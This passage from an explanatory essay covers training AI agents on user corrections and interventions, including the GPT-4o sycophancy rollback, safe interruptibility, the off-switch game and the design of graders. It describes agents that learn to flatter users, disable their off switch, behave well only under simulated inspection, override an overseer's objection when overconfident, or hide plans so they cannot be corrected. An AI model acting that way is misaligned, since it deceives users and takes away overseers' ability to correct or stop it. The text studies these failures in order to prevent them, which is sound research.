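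Some evidence suggests that feedback helps more when it shows where a model went wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on three kinds of feedback about its reasoning. A critique that followed the model's own steps beat a right-or-wrong score by 16.11 points and a reference solution by 5.27 points. The critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning had failed.

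In *UserRL* (2025), by contrast, scoring the whole interaction with a simulated user worked better than rewarding each turn separately. Both results make sense if feedback on individual steps helps only when it is accurate. Kara and Ersoy's critic examined every step, but a user who writes "No, use the other file" doesn't say which step went wrong.

### Silence, mistakes and personal taste

Users often say nothing, and silence is hard to interpret. CIPHER treats an unedited draft as a sign that it inferred the right preference. But the organiser might leave a draft alone because she likes it, hasn't read it, or has given up and is writing her own. Assuming that silence means disapproval would be wrong too, since only 1.25% of the WildChat messages expressed satisfaction.

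Later behaviour can help distinguish these cases. Cursor's measure of whether edits stay in the code is better evidence than the absence of a complaint, though bad code can stay too if nobody notices the bug. When there isn't enough evidence, software can record the result as unknown, as TellOnce does in its checks, and leave it out of training.

Users also make mistakes and change their minds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people revised their goals partway through tasks and disagreed about what was good enough. Some preferences are clear but questionable. OpenClaw-RL, for example, learned to satisfy the simulated student who wanted to hide his use of AI, which his school might object to. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

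Noisy feedback is usually filtered out, and doing so made a big difference for Jin and colleagues. But they count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise, and a filter that removes too much of this feedback could discard a correct but unusual request.

A preference can also be right for one person and wrong for others. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Training a model on everyone's corrections without knowing who made them would tend to favour the larger group. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by including the user's persona, so the model can learn to behave differently for different people.

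Developers could also decide where each correction should go. "The soup has beef stock" describes a mistake that no vegetarian diner would accept, so it belongs in the training data for a shared model. "I prefer round tables" belongs in the organiser's notes. "No, use the other file" belongs in neither unless someone can work out why the agent should have known which file to use.

### The GPT-4o rollback

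Training on users' reactions can make a model worse, even when those reactions are sincere. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause.

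OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

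The trial wasn't an independent check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and when users compare it with the old one. Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups has a similar weakness, since an agent could lower it by making bad work sound finished.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, said that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

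Corrections give developers some protection that thumbs-up ratings don't, because a correction contains a claim that software can check. When the organiser writes that the soup has beef stock, software can check the ingredient list before it trains on her message. Developers who train on approval need a separate measure of whether the work was right, and they need to give it enough weight that pleasing the user can't make up for getting the order wrong.

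## What learning from interventions does to an agent's incentives

RLIF trains robots by penalising takeovers, and this way of learning from interventions can go wrong. Suppose a developer similarly trains the dinner agent by subtracting a point whenever the organiser steps in. The agent can avoid the penalty by booking the right dinner, but also by paying the deposit before it shows her the menu, because by then she has less reason to object.

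The problem can arise without an explicit penalty. An agent rewarded for finishing a task loses reward when something stops it from finishing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) warns that such an agent may eventually learn to disable its stop button. As *ShutdownMod* (2026) summarises the theory, avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Some tests have found models resisting shutdown, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this evidence is too limited to show what models would do when the stakes are catastrophic.

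### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong start with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, an unintended effect of the shutdowns.

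Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. If π is the policy the agent has learned and s is its current situation, or state, it actually follows

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{INT}} + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi$$

Here π_INT is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ scales that probability down. A policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually chooses actions as good as those of the best policy for a world without them. θ has to start below 1 because a robot that is stopped every time it goes outside never learns what reward it could get there. θ then rises towards 1 during training.

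Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \cdot \text{target}$$

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

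The learning rate α sets the size of each update, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken there.

Suppose the dinner agent fills in a payment form, which earns no reward by itself. It estimates that paying from there is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0, but the organiser interrupts and makes it wait. Without discounting, Q-learning's target for filling in the form is still 10, because paying is still the best next action. Sarsa's target is 0, because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is waiting. After enough interruptions, a Sarsa agent will avoid the form, or look for a way to pay where the organiser can't stop it.

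Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step where it may be interrupted. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8. The second is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to choose the first.

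Sarsa needs only a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. In the payment example, that action would usually be to pay, so the target would stay close to 10.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the training data, though it seems simpler, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If people mostly interrupt runs that are going badly, deleting those runs makes the behaviour behind them look better than it is. Similarly, Cursor's Composer learned to produce broken tool calls because the training data left them out.

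Safe interruptibility assumes that the original reward is correct. This holds for the robot in the rain, because the rain doesn't make its outdoor job less valuable. But the organiser interrupts because the beef dinner is no longer worth 10. If the agent learns nothing from her interruption, it will try to pay for beef again, so the developer also has to change the reward.

The definition also covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that it doesn't help with an agent that can foresee being stopped and plan around it. Sometimes, though, people want an agent to plan for being stopped. If the organiser says she will halt everything at five o'clock, the agent shouldn't start a booking at two minutes to five. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

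### Which methods ignore an intervention

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any situation where the action that happens may differ from the one the agent chose. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the chances of each next state. Langlois and Everitt add a function to this model, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent an interruption, a rule that blocks certain actions or a damaged robot arm.

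One study tested four learning methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random and it struggles to reach the goal.

| Method | Response to modified actions | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
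|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa, which updates using the action its policy would choose next | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa, which updates using the action that happens next | Adapts to later ones, but not to one affecting its current action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for whichever policy earns the most | Adapts to all of them | Yes | No |

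Every method that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. An agent that ignores interruptions, in this sense, also ignores damage to itself, because both change its actions in the same way. (Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies during training in the off-switch world, probably because of a fixed learning rate.)

In a third test, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in a simulation before letting it act. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well only in the simulation. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept misbehaving in both settings, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Langlois and Everitt suggest that these two may be preferable despite their lower reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

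A developer can sometimes choose which interventions an agent adapts to by choosing which action the software records. If it records the action that was carried out, Q-learning ignores the intervention. If it records the action the agent chose, followed by the result, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and adapts to it, so the agent would learn to avoid the whisky.

### The off-switch game

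*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats an interruption as evidence about what the person wants. A robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for that person, but it isn't sure whether the action would achieve that.

Suppose the dinner agent is about to pay the deposit. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that paying is worth +10 to the organiser and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −10. Not paying is worth 0. If she always makes the right decision, the expected values are

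$$\text{act: } 0.7(10) + 0.3(-10) = 4 \qquad \text{defer: } 0.7(10) + 0.3(0) = 7$$

Deferring is worth 3 more because the overseer stops the bad payments and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect overseer is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This works only if her decision depends on whether the payment is good. If she approved 70% of payments at random, deferring would be worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, and the agent would do better to go ahead. An agent that treats the organiser's "stop" as a random event, like a power cut, therefore has a reason to prevent it.

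Real overseers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the payment is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.7(1-e)(10) + 0.3e(-10) = 7 - 10e$$

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6. At 30%, which is also the agent's own chance of being wrong, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the agent leans towards acting, deferring is better than acting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent.

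A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the person allows an action of value U at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β at 5, the organiser would wrongly reject a payment worth 10 about 12% of the time, but a choice of napkins worth 1 about 45% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that its choice depends on just five statistics.

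An agent shouldn't defer to an overseer who is too unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The basic game also leaves out any loss caused by waiting. In the caterer example, if the caterer would give the date to someone else while the organiser was in a meeting, and the loss would be greater than 3, the agent would do better to pay without waiting.

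### An agent that is sure of itself

One objection is that a confident agent has little reason to defer. If the agent is 99% sure that the payment is good, acting is worth 9.8, while deferring to an organiser who makes mistakes 5% of the time is worth 9.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that an agent certain of an action's value should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes.

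An agent may also become more certain as it learns. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only new information the robot can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Researchers call a general version of this worry the problem of fully updated deference.

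A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent that expects better results if it keeps running will try to prevent a shutdown. Thorstad objects that nobody has asked this agent to stop. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be bad, and that a sensible agent would take it into account.

That reply is strong when the agent's confidence is reasonable. Suppose the organiser objects to 95% of bad payments and 5% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, an agent that was 70% sure a payment was good becomes only 11% sure once she objects, so it should stop. But an agent that was 99% sure is still 84% sure, and if it maximises expected value, it will pay. If its initial confidence was a mistake, it will override her objection when she most needs it to listen.

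Developers need an agent whose uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent with a settled goal, but accepts that override can help when the agent has good reason to be uncertain and understands that people are its source of information about the goal.

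The agent's remaining confidence should also depend on whether the organiser is giving an instruction or offering a hypothesis. If she asks for a vegetarian menu and the agent is still 99% sure she wants beef, it has misjudged its evidence.

A stop shouldn't depend on this calculation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can guarantee that an agent will never gain by disobeying a shutdown command. If the penalty is 50 and finishing the task is worth 60, the agent gains by carrying on. The designer therefore has to give the command priority over every other objective. A stop enforced by the harness has that priority in practice, because it takes effect however much the model would gain by continuing.

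Another idea is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues on agents that collect coins in a grid world and can press a button to make the game longer. The trained agents choose between shorter and longer games at random, even when the longer one offers far more coins. This removes a reason to resist shutdown, but Thorstad objects that it can greatly reduce performance. A dinner agent trained this way might abandon a booking it could finish in another ten minutes.

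### How far the results reach language models

The proofs about learning concern agents that keep a table of values and visit every state repeatedly. *The Veto Variable* says Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee holds only for certain algorithms and only in the limit. A language-model agent on a long task may never see exactly the same context twice.

The effect of interference also depends on the training method. GRPO, described in the section on training, is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it directly raises the probability of choices that led to high scores. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in a game where the software tended to pick the actions the agent was least likely to choose. Q-learning, which ignored this interference,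 averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies adapted to it and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the interference nor adapted well. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work, so the theory does not fully explain how interference affects the kind of method often used to train language models.

Language models also differ from the agents in the proofs, where an interruption replaces the agent's action and the agent seems to have chosen to stop. A language model instead reads a message from the user or a notice that its tool call was not run, and the payment it requested is still in the log. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this makes the interruption part of the environment, which even Q-learning adapts to.

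Training a model on many interrupted runs, as Cursor does when it retrains Composer on users' reactions every few hours, risks teaching it a lasting habit of avoiding interruptions. A single interrupted run can't do this if the model's weights are fixed.

The off-switch game is easier to apply because it doesn't assume any particular learning method, but it describes an agent that calculates expected values and cares only about the person's interests. Training may produce an agent that behaves roughly like that, or one that has merely learned to agree. The game can show what a well-designed agent would have reason to do, but not whether a trained model will do it.

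A theorem by Krakovna and Kramár suggests that agents will often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations, but it assumes that they are equally likely to learn any reward that fits their training. Thorstad argues that this assumption is implausible for today's models, which apply what they have learned to similar new cases. If so, practice at accepting corrections in many kinds of task could help agents accept them in tasks the developer didn't include.

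### Scoring the original goal or the revised one

Developers should check whether an agent can raise its score by making interventions less likely. Scoring a run against the original goal teaches an agent to ignore corrections, as the earlier section on training showed, and can also teach it to prevent them.

Suppose every organiser asks for beef, but half of them would change to a vegetarian menu if they saw the plan. The agent can show them the menu before it pays, in which case they object in time, or pay first, in which case they find out too late. It follows any correction it receives. It succeeds with 90% of beef dinners but only 60% of vegetarian ones, because they are harder to arrange. These are its average scores:

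| What the grader scores | Shows the menu first | Pays first |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| The revised goal, if a correction arrives | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| What the organiser would want after seeing the plan, even if she never got the chance to say so | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If the agent is graded on the original goal, it doubles its score by withholding information from the organisers. Grading it on the revised goal once a correction arrives is much better, because the agent gets credit for following the correction. But it still scores higher by paying without showing the menu first, since a correction makes its job harder. The agent benefits from showing the menu only under the last grader.

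That grader rewards the agent much as the off-switch game does, where the robot's payoff is the outcome's value to the person, whether or not she presses the switch. A developer can use it in simulation by deciding in advance what each simulated organiser would want. With real users, the developer could ask them at the end whether the result was what they needed, and count a late objection as heavily as an early one.

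*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a more general approach and constructs goals that lead agents to accept updates. In its grid-world test, agents could press a button to disable an interruption on the way to their goal. Agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while those with the other reward designs almost never did.

A run that a human stops also needs a score. Always scoring it 0 gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped, while always scoring it 1 gives an agent with a difficult task a reason to seek a stop, which Orseau and Armstrong also want to prevent. Their work builds on an earlier proposal by Armstrong to compensate the agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. In the practice runs described earlier, a developer could restore the saved state, let the agent continue several times without the stop, and give the stopped run the average score.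 If three of four continuations succeed, the stopped run gets 0.75.

The developer must still score those continuations against what the organiser wants. If the company called off the dinner for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, the agent keeps the credit for the work it did well. If the organiser stopped the agent because it was about to pay for beef when she needs a vegetarian menu, every continuation that serves beef scores 0, and so does the stopped run. The stop then doesn't lower the agent's score, so training discourages the agent from ordering beef without teaching it to avoid being stopped.
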